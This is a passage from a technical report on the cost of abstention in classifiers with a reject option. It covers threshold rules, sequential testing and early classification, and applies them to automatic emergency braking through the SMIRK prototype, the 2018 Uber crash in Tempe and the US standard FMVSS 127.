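The evidence that the rule improved results is weaker than it looks. Tortorella reports a higher average benefit with rejection in all three sets where it was possible, including an increase from 9.2 to 16.1 in the set with the doubled penalties. But the published figures with rejection match a sum that gives women with and without diabetes equal weight, while the figures without rejection weight each group by how common it is. Weighting both figures by frequency lowers the 16.1 to about 5, which is worse than the 9.2 without rejection. The other two sets still show an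 improvement. The test group contained only about 77 women, and the method chose its thresholds on another group of about the same size, so a loss in one set doesn't contradict the theory. The loss does show that a rule derived for exact probabilities can do harm when the probabilities are estimated.

### Three-way decisions

The same pair of thresholds appears in work on *three-way decisions*, which the computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed from rough set theory. Rough sets, which Zdzisław Pawlak proposed in 1982, deal with objects that look identical in the available data. For example, if ten patients have the same recorded symptoms but only seven have a certain disease, the estimated probability of disease is 0.7 for each patient.

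Yao's approach accepts an object as a member of the set if its probability of belonging is high enough, rejects it if that probability is low enough, and otherwise defers the decision. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the two thresholds as tolerances for wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. Yao calculates them from the costs of the decisions, and if correct decisions cost nothing, his formulas are the ones derived above. In Yao's terms, "rejection" means answering "absent", and Chow's rejection corresponds to deferment.

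*Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (Lang and Cai, 2015) lets the costs change over time. In its example, a cook has cracked five eggs into a bowl and is about to add a sixth. A bad egg would spoil the other five, but cracking it into a separate bowl means extra washing-up. If an egg costs 1 today and 1.2 tomorrow, the possible loss rises from 5 to 6. Suppose washing the extra bowl costs 0.5 on both days. The cook should then use the main bowl if the egg's chance of being good is above 90% today, or above 91.7% tomorrow.

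Their numerical example shows how a reject region can close as time passes. In the notation used here, the average costs at time $t$ are $a_1=3t+3$, $M=4t+9$, $a_0=2t+6$ and $F=3t+17$. The thresholds work out as follows:

| Time $t$ | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.591 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.538 |

The thresholds cross at about $t=2.5$. By $t=3$, a probability of 0.55 satisfies both the rule for answering "present" and the rule for answering "absent". An abstention still costs less than either error, but $a_1/M+a_0/F$ is now 1.03, and there is a range of probabilities where abstaining is best only when this sum is below 1. The correct rule is now the single threshold $F/(F+M)=0.553$, so the answer at 0.55 is "absent". A program that recalculates its thresholds as conditions change therefore needs to check this sum each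 time.

Lang and Cai also treat the costs as uncertain. When each cost is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, they use the midpoint, which is the average cost. In another version, they use the cost ranges to compute a range for each threshold, which can be too wide to be useful. In one of their examples, the upper threshold at $t=0$ could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

### Different costs with the same thresholds

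Researchers disagree about how easily a team can supply these costs. Cheng and colleagues consider the cost of a rejection easier to provide than a target rejection rate. Liu, Yao and Li call estimating the costs a main difficulty in applying three-way decisions, and Hu thinks information about them is rarely available, particularly for rejections.

Hu adds that very different costs can produce the same classifier. In the invented example with $F=1$, $M=20$, $a_1=1$ and $a_0=0.05$, an abstention costs 20 times as much when the thing is present as when it is absent. But the two thresholds would be the same if an abstention cost 1 in both cases, a false alarm cost 1.95 and a missed detection cost 381. The detector would make the same decision on every input, so nobody could infer the costs from its decisions. Hu therefore recommends choosing the two thresholds directly.

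This is reasonable for a detector that always works in the same conditions. If conditions vary, a team would have to choose a pair of thresholds for each operating state, and it would need some idea of the costs to choose sensibly. The costs also determine how much a reject option is worth. At a posterior of 0.30, abstaining costs 52% less than answering "present" under the original costs but only 27% less under the alternative costs. This difference could determine whether a better fallback system is worth its price.

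### Why a plot of errors against rejections can mislead

Researchers commonly compare classifiers with a reject option by plotting the error rate $E$ against the rejection rate $R$. With constant costs, these two rates determine the average cost per input, which is $E+cR$ when an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. A classifier that makes fewer errors at every rejection rate therefore has a lower average cost at every value of $c$.

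With varying costs, the average cost is

$$\sum_s\big[M(s)\,m(s)+F(s)\,f(s)+a_1(s)\,r_1(s)+a_0(s)\,r_0(s)\big].$$

Here $m(s)$ and $f(s)$ are the shares of all inputs that are missed detections and false alarms in state $s$. The shares on which the detector abstains are $r_1(s)$ when the thing it is meant to detect is present and $r_0(s)$ when it is absent. The plot adds all the errors together and all the abstentions together, so the cost can't be calculated from it.

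In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compare two methods that rejected the same share of inputs but a very different mix of positives and negatives. Only 8% of the cases in their data set, which describes abalones (a kind of shellfish), were positive. An existing method, which limited total rejections to 20% and treated both kinds of error as equally costly, rejected 55% of the positive cases and 17% of the negative ones. Their own method, which limits rejections separately for each class, rejected 19% of the positives and 20% of the negatives.

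For every 1,000 cases, the existing method rejected about 44 positives and 158 negatives, while the new one rejected about 15 positives and 185 negatives. Both rejected about 200 cases in total, so they would have the same rejection rate on a plot of errors against rejections. But with the invented abstention costs of 1 for a positive and 0.05 for a negative, the total abstention cost was about 52 under the existing method and 24 under the new one.

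A plot can even favour the more expensive system. Take the earlier example of two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. Suppose the system spends half its time in a state where $c(s)=0.1$ and half in a state where $c(s)=0.5$, with an error costing 1 in both. A detector that adjusts its threshold rejects 52% of inputs in the first state and none in the second. Another detector uses one fixed threshold and has the same overall rejection rate:

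| | Overall rejection rate | Overall error rate | Average cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to the state | 26% | 8.8% | 0.114 |
| Fixed threshold | 26% | 6.2% | 0.140 |

The fixed threshold looks better on the plot because it makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate, as Chow's proof guarantees. But its cost is about 22% higher, because half of its rejections happen in the state where rejecting has a high cost.

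The plot still ranks detectors correctly within a single state if both kinds of error have the same cost and all abstentions have the same cost. To compare detectors across states, a team can count errors and abstentions separately for each state and true class, multiply each count by its cost, and add the results. If one detector has no more errors or abstentions than another in any of these categories, its total cost is no higher, whatever the individual costs are. The team needs cost estimates only when each detector does better than the other in some categories.

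## When does it pay to wait for another look?

A detector that abstains on one image may be able to answer on the next. So far, this report has taken the abstention costs $a_1$ (when the thing is present) and $a_0$ (when it is absent) as given. When abstaining means waiting for another look, a team can calculate both from the harm of a late answer and the errors that remain after that look.

### Wald's sequential test

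The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic theory in the 1940s. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis had brought him a problem from weapons testing, where an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that firing the rest was pointless. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* takes observations one at a time, updates the odds between two hypotheses after each, and stops when the odds cross an upper or lower threshold.

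Suppose each image gives a reading of "present" or "absent" that is right 95% of the time, and errors on different images are independent. A "present" reading is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely with a pedestrian in the road as without one, so it multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 19, and an "absent" reading divides them by 19. Starting from a posterior of 0.30, one "present" reading raises it to 0.89 and a second raises it to 0.994. With thresholds of 0.99 and 0.01, the detector stops once it has two more readings of one kind than of the other.

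The thresholds in Wald's test stay fixed because there is no deadline and every look carries the same penalty. A detector with a posterior of 0.9 therefore makes the same decision after thirty images as after three. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) notes that the test is optimal for two classes when the observations are independent and identically distributed, but only asymptotically optimal for several classes with dependent observations.

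### Comparing an answer now with an answer later

If the number of looks is limited, the value of waiting depends on how many remain. The standard method is *dynamic programming*, which starts at the last possible moment and works backwards. Let $g(q)$ be the expected cost of the better answer at posterior $q$, let $\lambda$ be the cost of another look, and let $V_h(q)$ be the lowest achievable expected cost with $h$ looks left. In the form that Tianwei Yu (2026), in *CC-AOS*, uses,

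$$V_0(q)=g(q),\qquad V_h(q)=\min\{\,g(q),\ \lambda+\mathbb{E}[V_{h-1}(q')]\,\},$$

where $q'$ is the posterior after the next observation. With no looks left, the detector has to answer. With one left, it compares the cost of answering now with the average cost of answering after the next observation, and so on back to the present.

Here $\lambda$ is the same whatever the truth is, but when a car approaches a possible pedestrian, a delay does harm mainly if the pedestrian is there. Leifer and Slud (2002) include a similar cost in their work on clinical trials with interim data checks, where a correct but late decision has an opportunity cost.

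### One more image before braking

Take the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed detection, with a posterior of 0.30 that a pedestrian is in the road. Braking now has an expected cost of 0.70. The alternative is to wait for one more image, which is right 95% of the time, and do what it indicates. If a pedestrian is there, braking one image late adds harm $d$. The possible costs of waiting are:

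| | Pedestrian present (0.30) | No pedestrian (0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Next image right (0.95) | $d$, for braking late | 0 |
| Next image wrong (0.05) | 20, for a missed detection | 1, for a false alarm |

The expected cost of waiting is therefore

$$0.30\,(0.95d+0.05\times20)+0.70\times0.05\times1=0.335+0.285d.$$

This is below 0.70 only when $d$ is less than about 1.28. If the harm comes from collisions that earlier braking would have avoided, each costing 20, then $d=1.28$ corresponds to a 6.4% chance that waiting for one more image causes such a collision.

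In the notation of the two-threshold formula, $a_1=1+0.95d$ and $a_0=0.05$, so the car should brake at once when the posterior exceeds $0.95/(1.95+0.95d)$:

| Harm $d$ of braking one image late | Brake now above | Best choice at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.487 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.328 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.198 | Brake |
| 10 | 0.083 | Brake |
| No second look possible | 0.048 | Brake |

Even when waiting is harmless, the threshold is only 0.487. Above that level, the car would brake whatever the next image showed, because even an "absent" reading would leave the posterior above 0.048.

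If the car starts to slow down while it waits, a late decision to brake does less harm, so $d$ is smaller and waiting is worthwhile at higher posteriors. In a real braking system, $d$ would change continuously with speed and distance.

### Looking more than one image ahead

The calculation allows for only one more image, which can make waiting look worse than it is. Suppose the posterior is 0.60, and each image of delay adds harm of 0.2 if a pedestrian is there. Braking now has an expected cost of 0.40. After one "absent" reading the posterior would be 0.073, still high enough to brake, so the car would brake whatever the image showed, and the delay would raise the expected cost to 0.52. If the car can instead take up to two more images, braking at the first "present" reading and carrying on after two "absent" ones, the expected cost is about 0.19.

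*Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026), which applies stopping theory to training machine-learning models, gives a condition under which comparing one step at a time is enough. Once the comparison favours stopping, it must favour stopping at every later step. The example breaks this condition because the one-step comparison favours braking at 0.60 but favours another look after an "absent" reading.

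### Uncertain deadlines

Often nobody knows exactly when it will be too late to answer. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied an observer who must choose between two hypotheses before a deadline that arrives at a random time. They showed that the evidence required for an answer falls, or at least never rises, as time passes. The result depends on several assumptions:

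- The observations are independent of each other, given the truth, and all follow the same distribution.
- Both kinds of error cost the same, and each unit of delay adds a constant cost.
- The observer knows the probability distribution of the deadline, which does not depend on the observations.
- The longer the deadline has failed to arrive, the more likely it is to arrive soon, or at least the likelihood does not fall.
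- Missing the deadline costs at least half as much as a wrong answer.

The last assumption is needed because a guess between two hypotheses is wrong at most half the time. If missing the deadline were less bad than guessing, the observer might prefer to let time run out, and the range of posteriors in which waiting is best could widen. The fourth assumption fails for a deadline that is likely to fall at noon or at three o'clock but not in between. Once noon has passed, the observer again has time to ask for more evidence.

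The proof compares the costs of stopping and continuing at each posterior. When the posterior is near 0 or 1, the observer is almost certain of the truth, so another observation isn't worth its cost. The cost of continuing is a concave function of the posterior, so waiting is best either nowhere or in a single interval between two thresholds. As the deadline approaches, continuing becomes less attractive relative to stopping, so each step's interval lies inside the previous one.

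With a fixed deadline, the thresholds meet at the last chance to answer. If the deadline instead has the same small chance of arriving at every step, the observer's situation never changes, so the thresholds stay constant and need not meet. Frazier and Yu's claim is therefore too strong when they say that the thresholds eventually meet whenever the deadline is certain to arrive at some time. Without a deadline, the result reduces to Wald's fixed thresholds.

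In simulations, Frazier and Yu found that greater uncertainty about the deadline makes the thresholds fall earlier, because the deadline might come early. Raising the penalty for missing the deadline has the same effect, but the shift grows only with the logarithm of the penalty. A rough estimate of the penalty may therefore be good enough here.

Frazier and Yu's theorem does not directly cover a car approaching a pedestrian, since the two errors have very different costs and the deadline matters only if the pedestrian is there. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies deadlines that depend on the hidden truth. In its example, a company interviews an applicant who may accept another job, and strong applicants tend to leave the market sooner. Under the paper's general assumptions, the threshold for making an offer need not move steadily in one direction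 and may even jump. In the braking example, the threshold does fall as $d$ rises, but this follows from the calculation for that example, not from the theorem.

### Early classification with a delay cost

Research on *early classification of time series* studies the same trade-off in data that arrive point by point, such as readings from a machine or a patient. The usual objective is the sum of two costs, one for choosing the wrong class and one that grows with the time taken to answer. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, point out that many applications need unequal error costs and a delay cost that rises faster than linearly. In maintenance, for example, this delay cost may grow exponentially.

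*Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the weight on delay changes after training. The experiment used 20,000 synthetic series of 40 points, each with the shape of a digit hidden at a random position. As the weight on delay rose from 0 to 0.9, most methods learned to answer earlier, and their error rates rose. When the weight returned to its starting value, most methods returned to their original behaviour, but one that averaged over past losses recovered slowly.

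The practical gain over a simple threshold can be small. Tianwei Yu tested a single model on recordings of engine noise, giving it the cost of a look and the number of looks left as inputs. Its average cost was 15.75% lower than that of models fitted separately for each combination of those inputs, but it only matched fixed thresholds tuned on validation data. Each look had a constant cost in that test, so the result is weak evidence about situations where delay suddenly becomes dangerous.

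### When two images share the same error

The braking calculation assumes that the detector will be right about the next image 95% of the time, even though it is unsure about the current one. But whatever made the first image unclear may also affect the second. A pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background is just as hard to see a fraction of a second later. If the errors are independent, the detector would miss a pedestrian in both images 0.25% of the time. If it always repeats its first error on the second image, that rises to 5%, twenty times as high.

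Suppose the detector is right on 95% of all images but on only 90% of those that follow an unclear image. The cost of waiting at a posterior of 0.30 becomes $0.67+0.27d$, so waiting is worthwhile only if $d$ is below about 0.11, rather than the limit of 1.28 at 95% accuracy. If accuracy after an unclear image is below about 89.6%, waiting is never worthwhile at this posterior, even when the delay is harmless.

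A system that assumes 95% would wait when it should brake. At $d=1$ it would calculate the cost of waiting as 0.62, but the true cost is 0.94, which is higher than the 0.70 cost of braking at once.

The second image may also be better than average, because the car is closer and the pedestrian fills more of the picture. To find out which effect is larger, a team can use recorded images to measure how often the detector was right on the image immediately after one on which it abstained. A second sensor with different weaknesses may help more than a second image from the same camera.

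### Vehicles checking each other's warnings

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) directly compares waiting with answering at once in a simulation of vehicles that warn each other about hazards. The simulation places 150 vehicles and 40 recurring hazards on a grid of streets 2 km across. Vehicles within 250 metres of a hazard site report whether the hazard is active. Before an approaching vehicle is close enough to observe the site directly, it must decide from these reports whether to change its route. Some vehicles deliberately send false reports, for example by hiding a real hazard, inventing one or giving a false position.

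The approaching vehicle gives more weight to reports that are recent, come from trusted senders and were made close to the site. Contradictory reports increase its uncertainty instead of cancelling out. The vehicle decides once the evidence for one answer exceeds the evidence for the other by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Until then, it waits and checks again every second. Under the forced yes-or-no rule, the vehicle combines reports in the same way but decides as soon as it has one report.

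A vehicle may still be unsure when it arrives. Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared three policies for this case: keep to the route, follow the side with more evidence, or treat the hazard as real and take a detour. The test covered 14 kinds of attack, each with 10%, 25% or 40% of vehicles sending false reports, plus a control with none. Each combination ran 20 times.

| Rule | Missed hazards per 1,000 encounters with a hazard | Unnecessary detours per 1,000 encounters without one |
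|---|---|---|
| Forced yes or no | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Wait, then take no action if unsure | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Wait, then follow the best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Wait, then take a detour if unsure | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Waiting and then taking no action missed about 37% more hazards than the forced rule. Waiting and then following the best guess reduced both kinds of error in all 43 combinations of attack and share of liars. Like the forced rule, this policy ends with a yes or a no, so its advantage comes from deciding later, with more evidence. The delay meant that vehicles firmly decided to reroute only about one metre closer to the hazard on average.

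Of every 1,000 encounters with a real hazard, about 52 ended with the vehicle still unsure and taking no action. Following its best guess would have avoided the hazard in about 41 of these, or 78%.

The best policy depends on how the cost of a missed hazard compares with that of an unnecessary detour. If encounters with and without a hazard are equally common, following the best guess costs less than taking no action as long as a missed hazard costs at least 0.37 times as much as an unnecessary detour. Always taking a detour when unsure costs the least of the three policies once a missed hazard costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a detour.

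Abasıkeleş-Turgut also reports a *decision error* of 4.7% for the waiting rule and 7.2% for the forced one. Like accuracy on answered images, this measure leaves out the cost of abstaining, so the paper reports missed hazards and detours alongside it.

With 300 vehicles there were more reports, and the share of encounters that ended unsure fell from 5.4% to 1.8%. Taking no action then missed only 6 more hazards per 1,000 than the forced rule. The simulation assumed that every message within range arrives. Lost messages would leave vehicles with less evidence and make them unsure more often, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut did not measure by how much. The study also used a single street layout and the same threshold of 0.10 for every hazard, however serious.

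## What does abstention cost in emergency braking?

An automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. If the system abstains because the evidence of a pedestrian ahead is inconclusive, the car keeps going unless the driver brakes. The abstention cost therefore depends on how likely the driver is to brake in time.

SMIRK is a research prototype that runs only in a simulator, and its developers relied on the driver to brake if it missed someone. Uber also relied on a person to brake in its self-driving test car, but that person was looking at a phone when the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

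### SMIRK's detector and safety cage

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a safety case for SMIRK in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Theirs covers only a country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the system passes a camera image to a neural network trained to detect pedestrians. If the network reports a pedestrian, a *safety cage* checks the image before the car brakes.

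The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. If the reconstruction error is too large, the cage rejects the image. It makes this check only for objects at least 10 metres away, because the results at closer range were unreliable. A set of simple rules also checks for plausibility, for example that pedestrians are not in the air.

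The car brakes at full power if the image passes the cage and does not brake if the cage rejects it. A rejection is permanent, so a clearer image a moment later cannot reverse a mistaken one.

The cage acts only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent needless braking but cannot make the car brake for someone the network missed. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) are less clear about this in an earlier paper, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, where they write that the cage reduces the hazards of missed detections and later that it aims to reduce false alarms. The safety case supports the second description, since it introduces the cage to meet a requirement about rejecting false alarms.

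The 2021 design also included a request for the driver to take over when the cage rejected an image. The braking procedure in the safety case has no such request, so a driver would have no warning that SMIRK had withheld a detection.

### Why the developers ranked false braking first

The team held a workshop to identify and rate SMIRK's hazards, and found two. In the safety case, they rate a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but highly controllable, since the driver can brake. They rate false braking, which they call "ghost braking", as high in severity and very low in controllability, since the driver cannot counteract it. Borg and colleagues conclude in their 2021 paper that false braking is the main hazard because it might lead to rear-end collisions.

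A driver who can brake lowers the cost of a missed detection, $M$, but not the cost of a false alarm, $F$. The car does not brake when the cage rejects an image, so abstaining costs the same as answering "absent", and a lower $M$ also lowers the cost of abstaining.

False braking is dangerous partly because SMIRK is designed to always brake at full power. Braking gently at first would make a false alarm less harmful and weaken the case for withholding the brakes.

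### What the cage withheld

The team tested the detector on 208,884 simulated images that they had kept out of training. These are the main requirements and results:

| Requirement | Limit | Without cage | With cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
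| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The cage brought the detector's false detections within the allowed limit, but the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met all its requirements, but the last row of the table shows that it failed one. Their written requirement is that 99% of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but they report the results against a limit of 3%. With the cage, 2.3% of runs failed, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% that the written requirement allows.

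Within 80 metres, the cage removed 307 false detections and withheld 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for every false one. On these images, it would be worth having only if a false alarm were at least nine times as harmful as a missed detection. The ratio would be different on a real road, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian, while most objects that a car's radar picks up are not people. A cage used on the road would therefore have many more false alarms to stop.

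The withheld detections were also spread very unevenly across the three figures in the test images: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. None of these figures appeared in the training images. Of the 2,762 correct detections that the cage withheld, 2,546 (92%) were of the construction worker. Each figure appeared in about a third of the images, so the system missed the worker in about 9% of the images that showed one within 50 metres. This is above the 7% limit, which the team applied to all pedestrians together and separately to children, but not separately to the worker.

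The full system did better in simulated drives. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the cones, spheres and other shapes in 13 further scenarios. Only four of the pedestrian scenarios included the construction worker, too few to rule out a problem that affects 9% of images.

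None of these tests included a driver's reactions. They measured whether SMIRK could prevent a collision by itself, so they provide no evidence that a driver would brake if SMIRK did not, as the hazard ranking assumes.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the timeline in its final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

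| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
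| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way. It then planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible. The system detected an emergency but did not start braking for another second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

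### Classification failure and suppressed braking

Two failures kept the car from braking in time. For more than four seconds, the system misclassified Herzberg and wrongly predicted her path. Then, after it detected that a collision was imminent, it withheld braking, as it was designed to do.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also discarded her tracking history each time it changed her classification, so it kept predicting her path as if she had just appeared, even though the sensors had followed her for several seconds.

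The label "unknown object" is a kind of abstention, since the system had detected something but could not identify it. By default, the system treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This default is reasonable for a cardboard box but dangerous for a person walking towards the car's lane.

Uber called the one-second delay *action suppression*. During this second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

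In Tempe, the system withheld a correct answer during the delay. Herzberg was not a cyclist, but the system correctly predicted that the car was about to hit her. Waiting for a second look can be worthwhile when there is time, as the previous section explained, but here it left only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The rules for what the system did after the delay generally made emergency braking very unlikely. The system defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within those same limits. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. Since a collision usually becomes harder to avoid as the car gets closer, the system would normally brake hard only if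 the danger had lessened during the delay, for example because the other person had moved away.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car could have stopped before reaching Herzberg, within its own braking limits, if it had started to brake at least about 2.3 seconds before impact. It missed this chance because it misclassified her and predicted her path wrongly.

When the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was a little over 20 metres from her. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph. If the braking had built up only as fast as the system's limit allowed, the car would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph. Suppressing the brakes therefore lost the chance of a slower impact, but by then the system probably could not have avoided hitting her within its limits.

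Gentle braking while the system was unsure would also have helped. If the car had slowed at 2 m/s² from 3.8 seconds before impact, when the classification began to alternate, it would have reached the point of impact at about 24 mph and nearly a second later. Herzberg might have been out of its path by then.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The claim comes from the company itself, but it fits the calculation above, in which braking at that point would have left plenty of room to stop.

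### The operator and the disabled factory brakes

Uber treated the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Its rules required her to watch the road, with her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. But she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave the actual operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators poorly and failing to address *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

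Uber had removed two other safeguards. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, as Fortune reports. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving system was active. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said its system was not compatible with Volvo's at the time.

The NTSB concluded that turning off the Volvo systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection. Uber later made those systems available during automated driving, brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. Making the Volvo systems available can lower the abstention cost because, if one system abstains from braking, a second system that brakes independently can prevent the harm, just as a driver can.

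### The case for holding back

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. If a car brakes hard on an open road for no reason, the car behind may hit it. After several false alarms, the driver may also switch the system off, if the car allows it, and lose its protection when a pedestrian does step into the road. The cost of a false alarm should include this later loss of protection as well as the immediate risk of a collision.

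Even a small false-alarm rate can be intolerable if the system makes enough decisions. At ten images a second, SMIRK's limit of 0.1% per image would allow a false detection every 100 seconds on average. SMIRK avoids this by using the camera only when the radar shows an object on a collision course.

Recent figures on false braking are sparse. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking publication, describes an investigation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened in May 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks. The investigation covers 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle in the road, including some in which the truck stopped completely in its lane. It was still open in November 2026. Truck drivers have also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves caused false braking.

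These reports confirm that false braking happens and can be dangerous, but we can't work out how often it happens from them, because a complaint count leaves out unreported incidents and doesn't include how far the trucks had travelled. The figures also come from heavy trucks, which stop very differently from cars.

### How the US standard tests both errors

In May 2024, NHTSA, the U.S. vehicle safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), a standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarizes its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and it must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. When a collision is imminent, it must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

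Between 62 and 90 mph, then, a car has to brake even if it can no longer avoid the collision. Uber's system in Tempe, by contrast, braked hard only when it could prevent the collision.

Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the standard also includes two tests for false braking. The car must not brake sharply when it drives over a steel plate in the road or when it passes between two parked cars.

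A car that brakes at everything or hardly ever brakes therefore can't pass. The standard has no separate category for abstention, so if the detector abstains and the car doesn't brake, the car fails a collision test just as it would if the detector had reported "absent". The two false-braking tests cover only a small part of the situations a car encounters on the road, so passing them doesn't show that false alarms will be rare in ordinary traffic.

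A car must also warn its driver when the braking system malfunctions. *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026), an article on the Russian motoring site 110km.ru, says the warning must appear within 15 seconds. This helps a driver who would otherwise rely on a broken system for the rest of the journey. Like the underwater vehicle's camera health monitor, the warning would not help when the system withholds a detection.

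On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give most manufacturers until September 2031 to comply, two years after the current deadline. The agency justified the extension by saying that 2025 models did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA completes the change, although some trade publications reported the extension as final. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

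The industry's main objection is unwanted braking. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, quotes the head of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents large carmakers. He says that without substantial changes, the standard will make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate their drivers. The group sued to block the standard in January 2025, and the case is still pending. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

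SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency has invited data on the dangers of unexpected braking. The rate of false braking per mile and the number of collisions it causes would be more useful here than either side's general claims.

### Does the cost rise as the driver does less?

SMIRK and the Tempe crash suggest that holding back becomes more costly as the driver's role shrinks. A simple calculation supports this. Take the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed detection, and let the 20 apply only if nobody else brakes in time. If the driver brakes in time with probability $h$, the expected cost of not braking for a pedestrian is $20(1-h)$. The system should then brake when the posterior probability of a pedestrian exceeds

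$$\frac{1}{1+20(1-h)}.$$

| Chance that the driver brakes in time | Expected cost of not braking for a pedestrian | Brake above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 5 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 20 | 0.05 |

With these invented costs, a missed detection is less costly than a false alarm only if the driver brakes in time in more than 95% of cases. So SMIRK's hazard ranking could be right for an attentive driver but wrong for a distracted one.

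The driver's official role can be a poor guide to this probability. The operator in Tempe was officially fully responsible for emergencies, but she had almost no chance of braking in time. Automation complacency lowers the probability further, because a system that usually works well gives people less reason to watch the road. So the abstention cost can rise even if the driver's formal duties stay the same.

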